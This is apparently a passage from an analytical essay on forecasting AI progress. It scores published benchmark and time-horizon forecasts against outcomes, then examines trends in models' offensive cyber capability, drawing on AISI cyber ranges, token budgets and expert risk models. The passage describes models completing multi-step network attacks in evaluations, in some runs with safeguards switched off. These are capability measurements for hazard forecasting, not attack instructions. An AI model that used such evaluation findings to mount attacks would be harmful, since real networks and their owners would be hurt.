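In the worked example, the quadratic's BIC is 1.8 points lower than the bent line's, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 in the quadratic's favour. A forecaster who began by thinking a sudden change three times as likely as a steady acceleration would still slightly favour the bent line. For curves that reach infinity at a finite date, the forecaster's prior can determine the estimate entirely. The LessWrong reanalysis also fitted a curve of this kind to METR's data, and the estimated date hardly moved from the prior.

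More measurements would help only slowly. The quadratic in the example would soon predict horizons that are too long, but the forecaster could refit it with less curvature and it would still follow the past closely. After nine more measurements, almost two years' worth, the quadratic's misfit rises from 0.9 to only 6.7. BIC then favours the true curve by about 6 to 1, but measurement errors could still reverse the ranking. By that time, the horizon has grown from 8.5 hours to about 1,800, nearly a working year.

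## How published forecasts turned out

Some published forecasts can now be compared with what happened. They are a harder test than a fit to past data, because nobody could adjust the curve to match the outcome. When a forecast missed, the error may have come from the functional form, the parameter values, or the range of data used to fit them.

### Six methods, one functional form

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores in February 2025, then used one of them to predict how well AI agents would do in January 2026. (An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a file editor, that works through a task on its own.)

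Each of the six methods predicts a model's benchmark score from its release date or the logarithm of its training compute. Two methods fit a sigmoid directly from that input to the score. The other four first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, and then a sigmoid from ability to score. The measure of ability is either the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across many benchmarks.

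The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each later group from the ones before it. These are the root-mean-square errors for the best models of each period, where 0.1 means ten percentage points:

| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
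| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date with PC-1 did best, but the real forecast used release date with Elo, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Compute was no longer an option, since most leading developers had stopped publishing it.

The backtest doesn't compare functional forms, although it may appear to. If ability is $z=ct+d$ at release date $t$, and the score is $\sigma(ez+f)$, then substitution gives

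$$\text{score}=\sigma(ec\,t+ed+f)$$

All three date-based methods produce a logistic curve in release date, so the fall in error from 0.125 to 0.082 comes entirely from better parameter values. The direct method can use only record-setting models, while the sigmoid that maps ability to score can be fitted to every model.

The test periods were also short, some only two months, so the method's record gave little evidence of how well it would forecast a year ahead.

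### Too high on software, too low on hacking

For the real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used results from 17 models, the newest being OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. They made a low and a high forecast for different levels of elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low forecast assumes a simple set of tools, and the high one draws on the best public results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 33% of the problems with the simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up.

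The other two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking contests, and RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest.

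| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best scores come from well-elicited models, so the high-elicitation forecasts are the ones to compare them with. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was six points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. Both forecasts use the same straight line from release date to Elo, and an error in that line would have shifted them in the same direction. Most of the error must therefore come from the second step, which converts Elo to a score.

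The Cybench forecast seems to have missed because it relied on too little data. Every score in the paper is a multiple of 2.5%, which implies a test of 40 tasks, and the best model with the simple tools solved eight of them. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 36%. This range is 1.7 logits wide, and the forecast missed by half as much. Few people had yet tried to get high Cybench scores, so the forecast based on the best public results was barely higher than the low forecast.

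The functional form may explain part of the miss on SWE-bench Verified. The fitted sigmoid has a ceiling of 100%, but Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty. If a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling passes through 33% and 62% and later reaches 87%, a curve through the same two points with a 95% ceiling would reach only 85% by then. The ceiling cannot be much lower than that, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93%. A more realistic ceiling would therefore explain two or three points of the six-point miss.

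The RE-Bench comparison is the least fair. Pimpale and colleagues had no high-elicitation results for it and warned that their forecast might be too low. Their data list a score of 0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI lists 0.61 for the same model, the best result at the end of 2024. Starting from the higher score would have raised the forecast from 0.73 to about 0.84. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks. Even so, much of the gap between forecast and outcome remains, most likely because nearly all the models in the fit predate reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues had said could make progress faster than they predicted.

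#### Dates instead of scores

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach fixed scores, which is closer to what a forecaster of hazards needs.

| Score | Central forecast | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | by April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | by April 2026 |
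| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | by the end of 2025 |

The first forecast was very accurate. The other two scores came earlier than forecast, one by at least eight months and the other by about a year. All three dates are compatible with the forecast intervals, but the Cybench result is at the very edge of its interval. The RE-Bench interval is nearly eight years long, which is too wide to be of much use in deciding when a safeguard has to be ready.

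The April results come from Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*, which is testimony to a committee of the US Congress about AI and cybersecurity. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He calls the 87% forecast "largely on point" and concludes that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have come as a surprise. His description of the forecast is fair for SWE-bench Verified, where the leading models of early 2026 all scored around 80%. But the paper that made the 87% forecast also made one for hacking, which was much too low. Mythos Preview completed every Cybench task in April, eight months before the central forecast date for reaching 90%.

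#### Did people do better than the curve?

The survey's median respondent made nearly the same errors as the sigmoid on software and hacking but did much better on RE-Bench. One reason is that many respondents had newer information. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 respondents entered their predictions after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%. The data behind the sigmoid stop just before that announcement.

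Some respondents who expected about 90% on SWE-bench Verified argued that scores were on the steep part of an S-curve. But a logistic curve is already past its steepest point at 72%, which weakens this argument. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

The survey also asked about danger more directly, using the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium in 2025, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. Such forecasts are commonly scored by averaging the squared gaps between probability and outcome, so lower is better. These three average 0.26, slightly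 worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, but the same people's forecasts had been close on several benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the 30% to respondents underestimating how much models could help people without expertise, for which the survey had no curve.

### METR's trend, twenty months later

METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, is the most widely used extrapolation in the field. Starting from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, it predicts about seven hours for November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours that month on their new tasks.

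A four-month doubling time gives 32 hours, much closer to the measurement. That curve is also an exponential, so the error came from the growth rate, which depends on the data window. The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and applies the three doubling times that Greenblatt gave in August 2025:

| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 210 days | 7 hours |
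| 2024 | 185 days | 10 hours |
| 2025 up to August | 135 days | 23 hours |

The right window is much easier to pick now than it was in March 2025. METR's original paper had already compared growth from 2023 to 2025 with the long-term trend, leaving out its shortest tasks, and found that the rates agreed to within 11%. A forecaster who used only data from 2023 onward would have predicted a time horizon of nine hours at most. Only a window of about a year gave a clearly faster rate, and that window contained few record-setting models.

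The new tasks complicate the comparison, but they probably don't explain the gap between forecast and measurement. They would have to inflate horizons 3.7-fold for the seven-month trend to have been right. Errors in the human task times don't explain much of the gap either. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for these errors changed doubling times by less than 10%, and a change that small again gives a forecast of nine hours at most.

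#### A correction that may have overshot

A second forecast of the same measure shows how hard it is to react to new data. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the January forecast was much too low. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

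If the 27-hour horizon measured in November keeps growing at the latest pace, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December. The January forecast would then be too low, though 35 hours is well inside its range, and the revised guess would be about three times too high. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra was predicting horizons on tasks like those in METR's old suite. Still, the revision quadrupled the forecast because of a single estimate with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was weak evidence for such a large change.

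### Halfway between two trends

A broader review by the writer Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

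Todd's own formal forecasts date from August 2025. Three were within their intervals or on course to be, including a 6-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters had expected a 3-hour horizon, which AI reached in April 2026. Two of Todd's forecasts were far too low. For the end of 2026, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. By the end of 2025, the best scores were already 40% on FrontierMath and 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and the best FrontierMath score had risen to 94% by September 2026.

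Todd gives two reasons. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. Second, Todd read low scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but under a logistic link the same gain in ability lifts a score of 10% to about 18%.

A forecast "halfway" between two trends depends on what is averaged. If a one-hour horizon doubles every seven months on one trend and every four on the other, then after 20 months averaging the doubling times gives 12 hours, averaging the growth rates gives 15, and averaging the forecasts in hours gives 20. The 15-hour forecast will be wrong by a factor of 2.1 whichever trend continues, while choosing one trend risks being wrong by a factor of 4.4. Todd's compromise was therefore a reasonable response to not knowing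 which trend would continue, even though it was bound to miss if either did.

The FrontierMath results show that correcting the functional form alone isn't enough to make a forecast reliable. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened in late 2024, 24% after OpenAI announced o3 a few weeks later, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecaster could then have fitted a logistic curve, which is a straight line on the logit scale, through the latest score and one of the earlier ones. Starting from 2% gives a forecast of 91% for September 2026, but starting from 24% gives only 55%.

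Some of the largest errors were in forecasts made without fitting a curve. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because of a belief that solving problems with known answers was very different from having new ideas.

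Todd's conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow doesn't hold for every group or measure. In a review of 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was \$16 billion, but the actual figure was \$30.4 billion. That question's time window was also wrong, because the starting figure it gave for OpenAI was four months old. Epoch AI calculates that even with an up-to-date starting figure and revenue tripling in a year, the forecast would have been only about \$19 billion.

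### The AI Futures Project changes course twice

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed public record because its scenario, *AI 2027*, included numbers and dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts actual progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace on average, but individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about \$20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted \$18 billion.

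The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category, such as compute or revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute.

METR's 80% time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's April 2025 model. It was rising at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published chart, but that curve contained an error that made progress look about a third slower than forecast.

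The group turned the 65% figure into a new forecast by stretching the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year begins about 21 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 months, or late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the year to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, so a later acceleration would make the forecast wrong even if every earlier measurement was correct.

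By October, Todd estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. METR published its report on Anthropic in November, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They had updated their forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

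#### Was the model wrong?

An outcome with a 4% chance should happen once in 25 such forecasts, so one surprise doesn't refute a model. It does make the model less likely to be right, compared with any model under which a large speed-up was likely. If the outcome had a 40% chance under another model, the odds would shift at least tenfold in favour of that other model.

The outcome is itself an estimate. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is $2^{0.8}=1.74$, close to the group's 1.7. METR said an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising. At the same 80% share, that range puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution is 1.4, and the August forecast missed by less.

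The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose analysis of research compute supports a lower share, argues that forecasters reacted too strongly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdraws an earlier endorsement of METR's findings and objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that such AI will exist before 2028. People who expect it much later usually cite the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence about that.

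Lifland and colleagues checked their new forecast with several simpler extrapolations, which give different dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight line through research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential in the speed-up that staff report from AI | mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
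| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the functional form but discards most of the parameter values, leaving only the runs that reach a given speed-up. Fewer than one run in 25 reached it even in the most aggressive version, so the forecast relies on runs that the model's builders had thought very unlikely. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, moves the date later because most of the remaining runs had a larger speed-up that month.

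The group considered wrong parameters and wrong structure as possible reasons for the August error but could not reach a strong conclusion. Its forecast revisions support that caution, since it had lengthened its forecasts by early 2026 after a year of slower results, and in November it shortened them by at least a year because of a single report.

### Horizons inside the companies

Ramez Naam's main criticism is that a benchmark forecast can be accurate and still mislead if the benchmark represents real work poorly. The 80% horizon he extrapolated was 133 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 177 times as long as Google's.

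Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. Those ratios use the best model in the industry at the time. When Naam instead used the models that the companies' staff were working with, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

A gap remains even without extrapolation. Todd reports that METR's 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, already 15 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI (12 minutes) and 20 times the one for Google (9 minutes). It is still unclear whether an hour means the same thing on both scales.

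Task times inside OpenAI probably aren't directly comparable to METR's. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, like a newly hired contractor, on tasks with clear instructions. Company staff know their own code and remember earlier conversations, so they finish the same work sooner. If a newcomer needs four times as long as an insider, a 12-minute task inside OpenAI counts as 48 minutes on METR's scale, and a ratio of 33 falls to about 8.

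Impossible tasks matter even more at 80% success. If 10% of the tasks that staff give an AI can't be done as written, the AI has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's success curve, with the slope of 0.6 estimated for Opus 4.6, this cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.2. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the factor is ten, and at 20% the AI has no 80% horizon.

If insiders have a fourfold advantage and one task in ten is impossible, a ratio of 33 falls to 2.6. Both assumptions are guesses, and another adjustment would widen the gap. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28 to 47%. Naam's ratios show that a forecast for self-contained tasks must be converted before it can serve as a forecast for research inside a company, and nobody has measured that conversion well. The ratios therefore don't show that METR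 measured badly.

Constant differences of this kind can't explain Naam's other finding, that horizons inside OpenAI grew slowly from June to October. But the benchmark trend implies only slightly more than one doubling over those months, and a small change in the mix of tasks could hide that much growth. For example, staff may have handed over harder work as they came to trust the AI.

### Few independent tests

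These forecasts overlap too much to count as separate tests. Pimpale and colleagues, the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* all predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. They were predicting the same benchmark, for the same few companies, within about five months of one another, so this is closer to one miss than three. If the errors of $n$ forecasts have an average correlation of $\rho$, they tell as much about the typical error as

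$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Reasoning models alone affected nearly every forecast made around the start of 2025, and no amount of further scoring will turn their arrival into more than one event.

Selection bias is a further problem, because the record leaves out people who never checked their predictions. Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project each graded their own work. All three reported embarrassing misses, which is some reassurance that they graded honestly, but it doesn't show that their results are typical of forecasters.

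The results are still informative about short forecasts because the choice of window mattered so much. Over 20 months, it changed the forecast from METR's trend about threefold, far more than switching from an exponential to a gently superexponential curve would have. Those two curves would have taken several more years to diverge noticeably, and none of these forecasts has been running that long.

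## Cyber capability, a hazardous trend with a changing rate

The choice of window matters at least as much for offensive cyber ability, the hazardous capability with the best-documented trend. Three groups of researchers have applied METR's time horizon method to hacking tasks, and their estimates of the doubling time range from under five months to almost ten.

### The AI Security Institute's two lines

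The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI measures their horizons on a "narrow" suite of self-contained tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates an 80% horizon for each model, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and then fits an exponential to the horizons of the best models at each date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

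In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber capability. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The later estimate seemed robust, since leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software. But in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed far above both trend lines.

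A rough calculation shows how large the miss was. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out in September 2025, so suppose the best 80% horizon at the time was 32 minutes, twice Sonnet 4.5's. Reaching eight hours would take 3.9 more doublings, which would put it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every eight months and in April 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. But in AISI's spring 2026 tests, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

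Those six tasks are too few to show how far above the lines the two models were. Even if they were a random sample of long tasks, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't show where either model starts to fail. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and warned that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

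### Choosing a window means choosing a bend

Sean Peters, a software engineer, had tried the same method in a hobby project, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). Peters fitted an exponential to seven leading models released between 2019 and mid-2025 and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software. Each model tried each task once, and Peters estimated most of the human times with help from an AI.

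The project led Peters to found Lyptus Research, a non-profit that repeated the work with 291 tasks, using ten security professionals to calibrate the times. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the study's main results. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The two newest leading models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

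| Estimate | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | up to that date | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

Peters and Lyptus both started from GPT-2 in 2019, yet one doubling time is almost twice the other. Much of the difference seems to come from the earliest measurements. If the horizon doubles every five months, a six-minute horizon in June 2025 implies about 0.03 seconds for GPT-2, shorter than any task in the pilot. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2's horizon in the Lyptus study as 30 seconds. If a forecaster fits one straight line through the whole record, an uncertain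 measurement of an obsolete model can therefore change a forecast for 2028 by years.

Starting the fit in 2024 avoids that problem but introduces a hidden assumption. The earlier models still existed, so a forecaster who leaves them out is assuming that the slope changed. Written in full, the curve is a line with one bend:

$$\log_2 H=a+\frac{t}{\tau_1}+\left(\frac{1}{\tau_2}-\frac{1}{\tau_1}\right)\max(0,\,t-t_0)$$

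Here $H$ is the horizon, $t$ is time in months, $t_0$ is the breakpoint, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the doubling times before and after it. Lyptus's second fit sets $t_0$ at the start of 2024 and $\tau_2$ at 5.7 months. The endpoints give a rough value for $\tau_1$. Going from 30 seconds in November 2019 to 3.1 hours in February 2026 takes 8.5 doublings. At 5.7 months each, about 4.4 of them fit into the period since January 2024. That leaves roughly 4.1 for the 50 months before it, so $\tau_1$ is about 12 months. The figure of 9.8 months averages the slow and fast periods, so it doesn't match the doubling time in either.

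The bent line has four parameters, but a fit to only the recent models shows two, which hides BIC's penalty for the breakpoint. The bent line also doesn't allow for a second change in slope. AISI's line for the period since late 2024 had the same limitation, and the results for the next two models did not fall on it.

If the 3.1-hour horizon of February 2026 keeps growing at its rate since 2019, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in October 2030. At its rate since 2024, it will reach it in October 2028.

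### How a token cap bends the trend

A model's horizon also depends on how much text it may process before the test ends. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. That increase is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. With no change to the model, the higher limit moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month from October 2028 to the end of 2027.

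Over that range, the horizon grew roughly as the 0.76 power of the token budget. If every model had the same exponent, a larger budget would multiply all the horizons by the same factor and not change the doubling time. But AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. If the best model of early 2024 gained nothing from the extra budget and GPT-5.3 Codex gained 1.76 doublings, the 4.4 doublings since January 2024 would become 6.1, and the doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to 4.1. A low token budget can therefore make an accelerating trend look like a slower exponential.

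A token cap can even produce a false plateau. Once a task needs more tokens than the cap allows, a more skilled model will still fail unless it also uses fewer tokens. In a mild case, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of AISI's six longest tasks under the cap but solved it on every attempt without one. Peters had instead limited models to 15 to 25 tool uses per task, although the hardest problem took the fastest human team 25 hours. That limit may have lowered the measured horizons of the newest models the most.

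AISI keeps its cap because it makes models from different years comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But the cap is far below what an attacker could afford. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 at about \$85, so 2.5 million tokens cost about \$2 at the same rate. An expert's working day costs hundreds of times as much. A curve at a fixed dollar budget would be more useful for a hazard forecast than one at a fixed token budget, and it would probably be steeper, because the price of a given level of ability tends to fall.

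A bigger budget helps more on some tasks than on others. On two longer exercises, AISI found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no technical skill to get those gains. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench also rose with spending, but that spending more did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work.

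*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break encryption. Giving Claude Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two raised its successes on the first tier from 42 to 47 out of 49. The gain looks small because only seven tasks were left to solve, but the odds of success rose from 6 to 1 to about 23 to 1. On the unmodified schemes in the second tier, the extra time mostly exposed flaws in the software implementations and did not enable the model to break the encryption itself.

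### From narrow tasks to defended networks

A model with a long horizon on separate tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 3.1-hour horizon in the Lyptus study. In *Model Evaluation*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found that it was strong on well-defined single tasks but completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios. Its performance dropped when a task required long coordination or decisions under time pressure.

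AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a series of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all the steps are equally hard and a model has the same chance of getting through each one. The results then imply these reliabilities:

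| Model | Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 63% | 1.7 | under one in a million |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 91% | 9.8 | 5% |
| Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 98% | about 25 | 60% |

The last row also reflects a larger token budget. Even so, someone tracking only completed attacks would have seen almost nothing until 2026 and then a leap. The average number of steps gave an earlier warning, and Opus 4.6's best run had reached step 22.

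Harder ranges have not restored a measurable trend. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to go unsolved for much longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. These results cannot be used to estimate a growth rate, because the success rate rose from 0 to 100% between one model and the next, with no measurements in between.

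Cost remained informative after the success rate had reached its maximum. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost \$429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost \$168. A forecaster could track this cost for several more generations of models, though two data points from one developer are too few to fit a curve.

#### What the exercises leave out

The Zero Energy result came from conditions that favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Safeguards reduce what most users can do with a model but don't change what the model is able to do. A security team could stop the attack, so a horizon measured without one may be too long for a real network.

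Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware, with challenges in four levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor at the first three levels, but a single ability curve doesn't describe the results well. The gain was 2.3 logits on the easy level and about one logit each on medium and hard. Both models also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's levels don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models. Extrapolating from the easy level would give a much earlier date for solving real, difficult targets than extrapolating from the hard level. The elite level has no successes to extrapolate from.

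OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability is also hard to place on any of these curves. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet this definition. No horizon in hours corresponds to "many well-protected critical systems", so a forecaster has to choose a number to represent the threshold before extrapolating.

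Defenders can respond in ways that offensive tests don't measure. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without expertise can now solve contest problems they couldn't solve in 2025, when they had only chatbots to help. It adds that AI may also be helping defenders, which such contests don't measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Defenders design and monitor their own networks, and an attacker has to get through every layer of protection. Attackers choose the target and the time, and need only one success. If defenders fix flaws twice as fast, harm could fall while every horizon keeps rising.

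### The second curve, from a score to harm

A forecast of harm therefore needs a curve from ability to damage as well as a curve from date to ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate one. They built models of nine kinds of attack, each with four risk factors, which combine into an expected yearly loss. In simplified form:

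$$R(s)=N(s)\,A(s)\,P(s)\,D(s)$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. All four depend on $s$, the best available AI's score on Cybench or BountyBench, a second security benchmark.

Nine security experts estimated how the factors depend on the score for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. Language models playing experts supplied estimates for the other kinds. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to get a distribution for the total loss. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected loss above the level without AI, and systems that could solve every benchmark task raised it much further. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

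Because the factors are multiplied, the result is very sensitive to the shape of this second curve. The expected loss rises 2.9-fold if a better score raises each factor by 30%, and 5.1-fold if it raises each by 50%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about every factor. They disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their estimates also spread out as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the mapping is least certain at the high scores that a forecast of future danger depends on.

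The mapping also stops distinguishing between models once they complete every task in the benchmark. Mythos Preview did so on Cybench in April 2026, so a more capable model would get the same score and therefore the same estimated risk. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved a cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. A risk model needs an indicator that is still rising, such as the cost of completing a hard range, but switching to a new indicator means the experts have to estimate the whole second curve again.

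### When anyone can download the capability

The number of attackers depends heavily on who can access the models. Developers of closed models can monitor and block users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, so its release is a second threshold crossing, often more important than the first.

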